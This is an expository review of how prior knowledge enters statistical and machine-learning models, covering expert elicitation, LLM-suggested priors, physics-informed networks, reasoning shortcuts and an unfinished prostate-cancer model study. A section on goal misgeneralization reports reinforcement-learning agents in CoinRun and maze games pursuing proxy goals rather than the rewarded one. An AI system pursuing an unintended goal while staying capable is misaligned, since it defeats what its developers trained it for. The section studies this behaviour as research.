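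In elicitation, the anchor may be a relevant number, such as one from the dossier of earlier results that some analysts give experts. Critics worry that a dossier makes the session feel like a test in which experts have to match it. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications about clinical trials, 22 of which reported training the experts. Morgan and colleagues recommend training despite the critics' worry, because without a dossier experts may consider only the studies they already know. That seems right, but experts who have all read the same dossier are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

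### How much the choice of expert matters

In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) asked six researchers at the University of Amsterdam what small-to-medium effects look like in their fields. Each researcher placed virtual chips on a grid to show which sizes were plausible, and software fitted a curve to the chips. The means of their priors for a correlation ranged from about 0.03 for a social psychologist to about 0.41 for a developmental psychologist.

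Stefan and colleagues then used the priors to reanalyse 1,710 tests from published psychology research. For each test they computed a *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are if there is an effect (H₁) with how probable they are if there is none (H₀):

$$\text{BF}_{10} = \frac{\int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid H_1)\, d\theta}{p(y \mid H_0)}$$

A Bayes factor above 1 favours an effect. Its numerator averages the likelihood of the data over possible effect sizes, weighted by the expert's prior, p(θ | H₁).

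For most pairs of experts, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90 percent of tests. The lowest figure was 77.5 percent, for a pair that included the social psychologist. Pairs agreed less often on whether the evidence was strong, meaning a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10. Agreement on strength fell as low as 47 percent, again in comparisons with the social psychologist, whose prior put the effect so close to zero that the hypotheses of a small effect and no effect made nearly the same predictions. No test gave strong evidence for an effect under one expert's prior and strong evidence against it under another's.

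More data would not remove these differences between experts' Bayes factors. When an analyst estimates the size of an effect, a reasonable prior has less influence as data accumulate. But the ratio of two experts' Bayes factors approaches the ratio of the densities their priors gave to the true value. In one example, with a correlation of 0.3 and 260 participants, two experts' Bayes factors were about 110,000 and 60,000. Both are overwhelming evidence, so the difference would not change anyone's decision, but the same ratio could matter if the evidence were near a threshold.

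The study probably understates how much experts differ. All six worked at one university, and Stefan and colleagues told them to assume that the effect existed, had a known direction and was small to medium. Experts on a disputed treatment may disagree about all three.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Ten experts who give similar answers deserve ten times as much trust as one only if their errors are independent. Experts often learn from the same textbooks, trials and teachers, so one misleading study can bias all their answers.

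Suppose each expert's error has variance s² and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. Averaging n estimates then gives an error with variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2\Big) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If each expert's error has variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n experts' estimates has error variance s²(r + (1−r)/n). Adding experts shrinks (1−r)/n but leaves r unchanged. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.64s², compared with 0.1s² if their errors were independent.

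| Number of experts | Independent errors | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 3 | 0.33s² | 0.53s² | 0.73s² |
| 10 | 0.10s² | 0.37s² | 0.64s² |
| 100 | 0.01s² | 0.31s² | 0.60s² |

When r is 0.6, ten experts are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

Correlation also makes the experts look more reliable than they are. The error they share moves all their answers together, so the variance among their answers is only (1−r)s². An analyst who used the spread of the ten answers to estimate the standard error of their average would get 0.2s, when the real standard error is 0.8s.

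The value 0.6 is only an illustration. Cooke and colleagues cite the statistician Kevin Wilson, who found large error correlations in very few experts in the studies from before 2006. The good calibration of equally weighted pools also suggests that experts' errors on seed questions are not mostly shared. But correlations may be higher on the real questions if the experts all rely on the same few studies. A linear pool doesn't get narrower just because more experts join it, but it does get narrower when they agree, whether or not they are right.

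### Testing a prior against data

*Prior-data conflict* means that the data would be very surprising if the prior were right. The usual test, from the statistician George Box, compares the data with the prior predictive distribution. Penn gives a simple version. Let the prior have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let the data give an estimate m with standard error σ. Then

$$z = \frac{m-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad p = 2\,[1-\Phi(|z|)]$$

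where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small p indicates conflict, and a common threshold is 0.05. In Penn's example, the prior for a response rate has mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.10, and 18 of 40 patients respond. The observed rate is 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.08, so z is 0.79 and p is 0.43. There is no sign of conflict. Penn's software reports several other measures, but they all depend on the same distance between prior and data, so their agreement adds nothing.

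This test could have exposed Tom's mistake of ruling out rates above 0.5. After 120 successes in 200 trials, it gives a p-value of about 0.004 for his prior and about 0.02 for Ruth's, which allowed higher rates. After only 12 successes in 20 trials, Ruth's p-value is about 0.10, which most analysts would accept.

Vague priors are hard to contradict. If Ruth's prior had the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.20, even unlimited trials at a rate of 0.6 would give a p of about 0.21. This is reasonable, since a vague prior commits the expert to less, but it means that a prior can pass while giving very little information.

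Analysts can also use the data to compare experts. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts’ Beliefs* ranks directors of a large financial institution by how well their predictions of turnover match later results.

### Errors that no data can reveal

All of these checks need data on the quantity being estimated. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts ask experts because such data are lacking. If nobody has observed the quantity, m and σ in the formula don't exist, so the analyst can't compute p, and a report of "no evidence of conflict" would not be based on any test.

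A bias can also stay hidden when data are plentiful. Suppose a clinic measures patients' average blood pressure, θ, with a cuff that reads b units too high. With enough patients, the average reading approaches θ + b. The readings determine this sum but not θ or b separately, so the estimates of each still depend on the prior.

Suppose the clinic's prior for θ has mean 120 and standard deviation 20. An engineer who is confident that the cuff is accurate gives b a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true θ is 130 and the true b is 8, so the readings average 138. The posterior mean for θ is then almost exactly 138, with a standard deviation of about 1. This estimate is precise but wrong by 8 units, and measuring more patients with the same cuff would not correct it. The conflict test gives p ≈ 0.37, because an average reading of 138 is not surprising under such a wide prior for θ.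 Exposing the engineer's mistake would require a different kind of data, such as readings from a second cuff that is known to be accurate.

Seed questions about other instruments would not expose it, because they don't test this cuff.

An inaccurate prior is most dangerous when it has the most influence on the result. Morgan and colleagues note that samples in trials for rare diseases can be so small that the elicited prior decides the conclusion. Such small samples also make it hard to detect a conflict between the prior and the data, and the experts may have seen few patients themselves.

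Analysts can at least check how much a conclusion depends on the prior. Penn's software repeats an analysis under a sceptical prior, centred on the treatment having no benefit, and an enthusiastic one. It can also mix the expert's prior with a vague one, for example in the ratio 80 to 20, so that surprising data shift weight to the vague prior. If the conclusion changes with the prior, readers know it rests on opinion. But the conclusion will look robust if nobody thinks to vary the engineer's confidence in the cuff.

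### Language models as substitute experts

Experts often don't have time for elicitation, and large language models are trained on much of what experts write. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, prompt a language model for priors on the weights in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The language model gives a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. They repeat the request with 100 differently worded task descriptions and mix the 100 resulting bell curves into one prior.

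Capstick and colleagues' most convincing test concerns urinary tract infections in people with dementia. The data came from sensors in the homes of 78 people, with 371 days labelled positive or negative from urine samples. They compared priors from three language models with a standard bell curve centred on zero, which contains no knowledge of the subject. All three gave better accuracy at every amount of training data. With these priors, the predictive model needed only about 15 labelled examples to reach an accuracy that would otherwise have taken over six months more of data collection.

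These data were private, so the language models could not have memorized them, as they might have with public datasets, some of which have been online for decades. Capstick and colleagues also tested four public medical datasets, generally with good results. On the heart disease data, however, the priors from GPT-3.5-turbo were mostly standard bell curves and brought no improvement. The experiments tested the priors only against having no expert knowledge, so they don't show how these priors compare with a human specialist's.

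A language model can also make predictions directly, from a few examples in its prompt. Capstick and colleagues tested whether these predictions use the same prior that the model gives when prompted for one. They instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to predict outcomes as a linear model would, gave it random inputs without any examples, and worked out which weights would produce its predictions. They repeated this to get a distribution of implied weights, then compared it with the elicited prior on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The differences ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 across datasets. The implied weights were often centred near zero, as they would be under a prior with little information about the subject.

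The researchers suspect that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it when predicting, though its stated priors may instead not represent its knowledge reliably. Either way, a language model's stated prior is a poor guide to how the model will behave. After the model saw examples, its predictions roughly followed Bayes' rule on diabetes data but not on heart disease data. Using the stated prior in a separate statistical model avoids this inconsistency, because the software applies Bayes' rule exactly.

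Human experts present a similar difficulty. Colson and Cooke cite the argument that nobody can check whether an expert's elicited judgements match their true beliefs, because elicitation is the only way to learn those beliefs.

### Right directions, wrong confidence

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, used versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to suggest priors for the effects of risk factors on heart disease and of ingredients on the strength of concrete. They asked each model for a moderately informative set of priors and a weaker set, with a justification and a stated level of confidence for each.

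The moderately informative priors all had the right direction, implying for example that more water weakens concrete, but their widths were less reliable. Riegler and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each prior was from the estimate that the data alone would give. The divergence is especially large when a prior is narrow and in the wrong place, so lower numbers in the table are better.

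| Model | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

On heart disease, all three models' stated confidence was higher for their moderately informative priors, but for Claude and Gemini these were the worse set. Gemini's high average comes mostly from one variable, the patient's sex. On concrete, the moderately informative priors from Claude and Gemini did well, while ChatGPT's were far too narrow. ChatGPT's weak priors were so wide that they left out information the model evidently had. The language models were therefore not always overconfident, but their stated confidence did not indicate which priors to use.

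None of the priors improved predictions significantly. This is unsurprising because both datasets were large enough to outweigh them. Capstick and colleagues saw their biggest gains when there were few examples.

The data used to judge priors may also be unrepresentative. In the heart disease data, 46 percent of the patients had the disease, far more than in the general population. Priors drawn from studies of the general population could be right about that population and still conflict with these data. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the priors or the data are at fault. A conflict test has the same limitation, because it detects a mismatch but not its cause.

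### A new source or the same literature

When Riegler and colleagues asked three language models about heart disease, all three cited well-known research such as the Framingham Heart Study and the MONICA project. A cardiologist would probably draw on the same work. If so, a language model's prior is a quick summary of published research, which is useful to an analyst with no cardiologist available but adds little to a good cardiologist's opinion.

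Combining a specialist's prior with a language model's prior could do harm if both rest on the same evidence. If both came from one study of 20 patients, for example, an analyst who treated them as independent would give that study the weight of 40 patients.

Language models, like experts with the same training, can make the same mistakes, so asking several of them may add little information. In the heart disease experiment, all three models greatly overestimated the effect of age compared with the data and underestimated the effect of sex. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, three models would provide about as much information as 1.07 independent ones. AutoElicit gives all 100 task descriptions to the same language model, so the spread of answers measures the model's sensitivity to wording but doesn't reveal errors in the literature it learned from.

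Capstick and colleagues recognize that these priors may contain unwanted bias. They suggest using uninformative priors for sensitive inputs, and computing a Bayes factor to compare the language model's prior with an uninformative one. The first method needs no data, but someone has to suspect beforehand that the prior for a given input is biased. The Bayes factor requires labelled examples, and people usually ask a language model for priors because they have too few of them.

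## Domain knowledge built into machine-learning models

A biologist can tell a program that deep lake water is denser than shallow water, without stating any probabilities. *Knowledge-guided learning* trains a model on both data and explicit knowledge of this kind, such as physical laws, logical rules or the output of simulations. The survey *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) requires that the knowledge exist before training, separately from the data, and enter the learner explicitly. Just picking sensible input variables doesn't meet these requirements.

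Unlike Bayesian inference, which uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior with data, knowledge-guided learning has no general rule for combining knowledge with data. The engineer decides how much weight to give the knowledge, and training usually produces one model, without a posterior to show which other models remain plausible.

### Four places where knowledge can enter

Knowledge can enter through the training data. An engineer with few temperature readings from a lake can simulate the lake and add the simulated temperatures to the training data, but the model may then copy the simulation's mistakes. Alternatively, the engineer can train the model to predict only the difference between the simulated and real temperatures, so that it learns to correct those mistakes.

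Knowledge can also determine the set of possible models. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across a whole picture, which builds in the fact that moving a dog to the left doesn't change what it is. In the 1990s, researchers turned logical rules into networks, with a neuron for each part of a rule and a connection for each dependency. Training then adjusted the connections, so data could change the initial rules.

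A third place to build in domain knowledge is the learning algorithm, usually by adding a penalty for breaking a rule. For example, a surgeon's experience that larger tumours come with more affected lymph nodes can be written as an inequality, with a penalty when the model violates it.

Finally, people can use domain knowledge to choose or check the finished model. They can discard or flag predictions that violate known constraints. This can keep an impossible prediction from reaching a user, though it doesn't improve the model itself.

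### What the penalty does

The *penalized loss* adds the model's errors on the data to its violations of the knowledge. For a model f,

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_i L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, V(f)$$

Here L measures the error on one example, V measures how badly f violates the knowledge, and λ sets how strongly to penalize violations. Computing V requires inputs but no correct answers, so the penalty can guide the model even where there are no measurements.

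Suppose a probe in a lake reads a density of 998.6 kilograms per cubic metre at a depth of two metres and 998.2 at five metres. According to the density rule, the deeper water should be at least as dense, so the readings violate it by 0.4. Let a and b be the model's estimates for the two depths, and let the penalty be the square of any violation:

$$(a-998.6)^2 + (b-998.2)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, a-b)^2$$

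The loss is smallest when a − b = 0.4/(1+2λ).

| λ | Estimate at 2 m | Estimate at 5 m | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998.600 | 998.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 998.467 | 998.333 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 998.410 | 998.390 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 998.401 | 998.399 | 0.002 |
| hard constraint | 998.400 | 998.400 | 0 |

When λ is zero, the rule has no effect on the model. Raising λ shrinks the violation, but with this penalty no finite value removes it completely. The penalty is a *soft constraint* because it discourages violations but still permits them. A *hard constraint* allows only models with a ≤ b.

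But the readings could be right, because on a cold night surface water can briefly become denser than the water below before sinking. If the probe took 100 readings at each depth and the averages stayed the same, the soft constraint with λ = 10 would leave a violation of 0.333, close to the true 0.4. The hard constraint would still give zero, for the same reason that Tom's estimate could never exceed 0.5.

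This correction occurs only if the program adds up the errors. Many programs average them over all the readings instead. With λ = 10, the violation then stays at about 0.010 whether there is one reading per depth or a million. The rule's influence therefore doesn't shrink as data accumulate, as a Bayesian prior's would. With a sum, penalizing violations can be equivalent to using a Bayesian prior. If L is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, minimizing the total loss finds the most plausible model under a prior proportional to e^(−λV). But engineers usually choose λ by trying several values, and seldom to express how sure anyone is of the rule.

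Hevapathige, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026), in *From Specification to Architecture*, argue for hard constraints because a model can satisfy a soft constraint on its training data and break it under distribution shift. They propose a "theory compiler" that would turn a scientific theory into a network that provably can't violate it. The proof would show only that the network follows the theory, so a network that provably obeyed the density rule would still be wrong on that cold night.

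### Rough knowledge about places without data

Experts often know roughly what happens under given conditions without having an equation for it. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues, 2026) represents this knowledge as *landmarks*, each linking a region of inputs to a rough range of outputs. For example, a landmark might link places far from a chemical spill to low concentrations of the chemical.

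The pollution test simulates two spills along three metres over one minute. A small network is trained on 1,000 measurements from a narrow window of places and times, then predicts concentrations over the whole stretch and minute, for spills of varying size and position. One version learns from the measurements alone, and the other is also penalised for deviating from 40 landmarks. The table gives both versions' errors over the full domain, averaged over ten runs, and the average reduction in error per run.

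| Window | Measurements only | With landmarks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.675 | 7.258 | 5.47% |
| 2 | 7.300 | 6.834 | 6.46% |
| 3 | 8.285 | 6.086 | 24.89% |
| 4 | 7.797 | 7.505 | 3.76% |

The landmarks helped most in the third window, where concentrations are nearly flat and the measurements contain little information about the spills. But in the first and fourth windows, the guided network was still worse than always guessing the average concentration, which would give an error of 7.061. On a second benchmark, predicting how fast a piston moves, landmarks cut the error by 32 to 48 percent.

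Choosing the penalty's weight by ordinary cross-validation left the landmarks with almost no effect, because cross-validation never tests the model outside the window, where the landmarks are useful. For their main results, Dai and colleagues chose the weight using simulated answers from the full domain, which a real user wouldn't have. A rule that doesn't need those answers kept at least 90 percent of the improvement on the spills and at least 82 percent on the piston.

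The researchers also damaged the landmarks by deleting some at random or shifting them. The guided network still beat the one without landmarks in 35 of 36 conditions. This is encouraging, but the shifts were independent and averaged zero, so neighbouring landmarks could compensate for one another. Errors that experts share would not cancel this way. The landmarks also came from the same simulator that produced the test cases, so the experiment shows that good rough knowledge can help but leaves open whether human experts can supply it.

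### A sensible rule in the wrong context

HARMONIX is an experimental program that chooses chords for melodies. In *When Valid Decisions Are Not Enough*, Pavlíček, Pavlíčková and Molhanec (2026) used it to test two soft constraints that most musicians would find reasonable. When a melodic pattern returns, one rewards using the same chord again, and the other rewards repeating the chords' harmonic functions, meaning their roles in the key. The researchers compared the program's chords with human harmonizations of the same melodies.

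On melodies held out from tuning, the program chose exactly the same chord as the human 18.97 percent of the time without the two rules and 19.03 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then checked whether, in pairs of matching patterns, the program's chords moved by the same interval as the human's.

| What the human did | Pairs | Change with both rules |
|---|---|---|
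| Same pitch, kept the chord root | 5,922 | +5.00 points |
| Same pitch, changed the chord root | 2,639 | −0.99 points |
| Melody shifted, chords shifted with it | 1,064 | −8.93 points |
| Melody shifted, chords did not follow | 2,892 | +4.18 points |

The large loss arises because the repetition rule rewards keeping the same chords when a tune returns at a higher pitch, whereas a human may move the chords up with it. The average change, weighted by the number of pairs, is a gain of about 2.4 points, so someone who checked only the average would keep the rules without noticing that they harm some melodies.

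To fix this by applying each rule only where it fits, a program would need a way to sort the pairs without the human chords. The researchers used those chords to sort them, but a program wouldn't have them when harmonizing a new tune. The human version also isn't the only good one, so disagreement with it doesn't prove that the music got worse.

### When a network fails to learn a correct law

In *physics-informed neural networks*, the penalty comes from a differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes over space and time. The network takes a place x and a time t and returns a value u. A simple case is the convection equation,

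$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0$$

which describes a pattern moving at speed β without changing shape. The program evaluates the left side at a set of checkpoints and penalizes any value other than zero. Together with a penalty for missing the starting pattern, this is enough to train the network without any measurements.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that these networks worked for slow-moving patterns, but that their relative error reached almost 100 percent once the speed, β, exceeded 10. The equation used in training was exactly right, and the network was large enough to represent the true solution, a sine wave moving sideways. The researchers concluded that the penalty for violating the equation made the loss too hard to minimize. Reducing the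 penalty's weight, λ, made training easier but produced networks whose solutions did not satisfy the equation. Starting with a low speed and gradually raising it, or training on one stretch of time after another, cut the error by up to a factor of 10 to 100.

Others have since proposed different causes. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame rounding. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, the training program can't detect very small improvements in the loss, so it stops too early. When they switched a failed network to 64-bit arithmetic and resumed training, its error fell steeply.

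*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) shows that a network can obey a physical law at the checkpoints, the points where training tests it, and break it in between. An output of zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation but doesn't match the starting pattern. A failed network matches that pattern, then drops to zero, and the resulting violations lie between checkpoints, where training doesn't penalize them. On a related equation for waves, training with 64-bit arithmetic had succeeded with 10,201 checkpoints but failed with 144. Adding a penalty on sharp changes in the violation around each checkpoint made training succeed with the same 144.

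*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which neither more precise arithmetic nor a new architecture made every run succeed. Each version was trained from the same five random starting points on a convection problem with β = 50, and a run counted as a success if its relative error was below 5 percent. Moving an ordinary network to 64-bit arithmetic cut its median error from about 90 percent to 8 percent, but raised its successes only from none to one. A newer architecture succeeded in two or three of five runs, depending on the precision, when training included a penalty for disagreement between its predictions for overlapping stretches of time, and in none without that penalty.

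Von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) report in *PINNeval* that difficult training still limits physics-informed neural networks. They add that many earlier benchmarks tested each remedy in an otherwise outdated setup, so the remedies may rank differently in a good setup.

### Obeying a rule with the wrong concepts

Checking a law at more points can reveal where a network violates it between the original points, but it can't help if the network satisfies the law everywhere and represents the law's terms incorrectly.

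In a *neuro-symbolic* model, a neural network recognizes concepts in raw input and a set of rules determines the output from them. Such a model can produce correct outputs even when the network confuses the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a driving example. The network detects pedestrians and red lights, a rule makes the car stop for either, and the training data contain only the correct driving decisions. A network that labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian would still make the car stop when it should. If engineers later used its pedestrian detector to sound the horn, the car would honk at red lights. They would have little reason to suspect this, because the output is labelled "pedestrian".

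*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses these *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model gets accurate results from concepts with unintended meanings. The concepts, too, are underdetermined. A shortcut is an optimum of the training objective, so longer or more careful training won't remove it.

A small example shows how shortcuts arise and how to remove them. Suppose a network has to read handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the training data give only the sums of pairs. If the only facts given are that a picture of 0 and a picture of 3 add up to 3, and that a 1 and a 2 do too, then 16 ways of assigning values to the four kinds of picture fit the data. The network could, for example, read every 0 as a 3 and every 3 as a 0. Adding the fact that 0 and 1 make 1 leaves two assignments, and adding that 0 and 2 make 2 leaves only the correct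 one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like these in the supplied rules and gives an algorithm that adds constraints until the shortcuts are gone.

A model can also satisfy a rule through a shortcut, without applying it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can obey "if P, then Q" by never predicting P. Making the rule a soft constraint instead of a hard one usually preserves such shortcuts, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023). Labeling the rule's concepts directly would help, but it requires the human effort that the rule was supposed to save.

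### Whether scale makes human knowledge unnecessary

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should stop building their own knowledge into AI systems. In Sutton's account, such knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually perform better.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is probably the best example. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had some built-in knowledge, including the rules of Go. Those rules let a computer play a game and determine the winner almost instantly, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from about 4.9 million games.

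Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The FIL Hypothesis* that this speed was essential. FIL stands for "feedback information loop", the time a system waits to find out whether an answer was good. A million checks take 12 days at one second each, 114 years at one hour each, and more than 19,000 years at one week each. They hypothesize that slow feedback limits learning from data alone, so human knowledge becomes valuable again in fields such as chemistry, where a synthesis can take weeks.

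Their formula makes the argument concrete. If each candidate independently has probability p of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one in M trials is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^M$$

Suppose a laboratory can run ten week-long experiments at a time for a year, or 520 in all. If one candidate in a thousand is good, the laboratory has about a 41 percent chance of finding one. If a chemist's advice narrows the candidates so that one in a hundred is good, the chance rises to over 99 percent. If each test took one second instead of a week, the laboratory could run over 300 million in the year and would hardly need the chemist's advice.

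Rozanov and colleagues tested whether human knowledge helps language models write code for graphics processors, using 100 tasks whose answers can be checked in minutes. The models wrote a program, received feedback and tried again. Human programmers first make code compile, then make it run correctly, and only then make it fast, so the guided version added advice for the stage at which the program had failed. With this advice, the share of correct programs rose from 21 to 33 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 12 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The programs' speed improved little.

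The advice helped much less in models with extra training on code. A coding version of the same Qwen model improved only from 22 to 23 percent correct with the advice, and even without it did much better than the ordinary version did with it. Sutton would predict this, since more data replaced the human guidance. The result is also compatible with the FIL hypothesis, which concerns fields where such data would take too long to collect. The experiment can't be used to choose between these explanations, because it compared models with and without advice at roughly the same feedback time. A direct test would vary the feedback time and measure whether the advantage of human knowledge grows as it lengthens.

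## When the training data leave the answer open

When several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on new cases, more data of the same kind can't resolve the *underdetermination*. Bayes' rule shows why. For two rules A and B and training data D,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both rules make the data equally probable, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the learner ends with the odds it started with, however many examples it sees. People who want a particular rule must find data that are more probable under one rule than the other, or give the learner a prior that favours the rule they want.

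### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that it earns more reward, in this case for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

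They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. To separate this from plain incompetence, their definition requires that reward is low on the new cases and that, on average, the agent's path τ is more probable for something with a goal than for something without one:

$$\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

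The left side averages over possible goals, R, and the right side averages over fixed ways of behaving, d, that need not serve any goal. Each η is a prior, so even judging that an agent has the wrong goal depends on what the observer considers plausible.

The success rate alone can mislead about whether an agent has learned to pursue the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 percent.

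Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in is easier to learn, perhaps because it is simpler or brings reward more often. In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

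It is hard to predict which stand-in for the goal an agent will follow. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching colour rather than shape, 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young's agents, which also moved through mazes, tended to follow shape.

A few well-chosen examples can remedy this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. An agent that always ran right, and picked up 59 percent of the displaced coins by accident, would have lost only about 0.8 percent of the reward in such training (0.02 × 0.41), so a very small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level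 also worked, even when coins could appear anywhere at test time. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region during training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that developers can partly automate the choice of examples by training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This still requires situations that separate the goal from the stand-in, and a correct reward in them. A game designer can create such situations by moving a coin, but the developer of a medical model can't assign patients a tumour stage, and nobody can create every situation that a widely used system will encounter.

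### The argument for human priors

Where separating examples are unavailable, human knowledge might fill the gap. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Several rules fit the training data.
2. Those rules give different results on new cases.
3. People favour the intended rule.
4. People can convey that preference to the learner.
5. The learner keeps the preference when it meets new cases.

The game experiments support the first two for small agents. As for people's preferences, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues argue in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) that people learn from few examples because evolution, experience or both have given them strong common-sense priors about the physical world and human behaviour. They add that people also overgeneralize, for instance by stereotyping.

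How far to trust people's preferences also depends on the question. The designers of a game agent can largely settle what it should pursue, because the intended rule is whatever they want. But which rule correctly predicts whether a patient will survive is a fact about the world, and every doctor could be wrong about it.

### Doctors' expectations in a cancer model

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind of question in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, with the records of 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. About 75 percent were. The 23 input features included age, tumour stage and type of treatment.

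The researchers examined what the model had learned about a feature by giving every test patient the same value of it, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for each possible value. After training on 68,345 patients, the model's predicted survival rose and fell erratically as the original tumour's stage increased. Its predictions were also erratic as the level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use as a marker of prostate cancer, increased. Some of these reversals occurred where data were plentiful. A neural network also broke the expected pattern for tumour stage, but in a different way.

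The researchers then asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if nothing else changed. They kept the features on which most clinicians agreed and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine features for which an increase should only lower the chance of survival: age, other illnesses, PSA, four measures of the cancer's stage and two scores for how abnormal its cells look. The researchers trained a second XGBoost model whose predicted chance of survival could not rise when any of the nine increased and nothing else changed.

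The rules removed the erratic behaviour without reducing accuracy. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, which means each would rate a random survivor as more likely to survive than a random non-survivor 77 percent of the time. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random sets of each size. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, and above that the two performed alike. But their predictions for individual patients still differed, and with more data this difference levelled off without disappearing. Two models can therefore be equally accurate overall and predict differently for the same patient, as the first two premises require.

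To test whether a model with this much freedom would work equally well with any rule, the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that survival could only rise with age, tumour stage and so on. This model did significantly worse than the unconstrained one at every size of training set. The data left some questions open, but they were enough to show that cancer patients do not live longer as their disease advances.

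This control is reassuring only about gross mistakes, because it reversed nine rules at once, including some that hardly anyone would get wrong. One mistaken rule about a feature with little influence might leave the AUC unchanged, just as the correct rules did. Because these are hard constraints, the model could never learn that survival rises with one of the nine features in some group of patients, even if that were true.

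The study also didn't test the models under distribution shift. The test patients came from the same database as the training patients and were also diagnosed in 2004 and 2005. The constrained model behaves as doctors expect, which may make them more willing to use it, but it is unknown whether it would predict better for later patients or in other hospitals.

### Whether doctors recognize the better model

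Developers often teach language models human preferences by asking people to choose between two answers. Vallon and colleagues wanted to know whether this could work for a model that outputs only a probability. For each patient, they showed a clinician two bar charts, one from the constrained model and one from the unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five features that had most influenced the prediction, with the size and direction of each influence. The clinician chose the better prediction without being told how the models differed. Six clinicians each did this for 36 patients, after a training video and a comprehension test.

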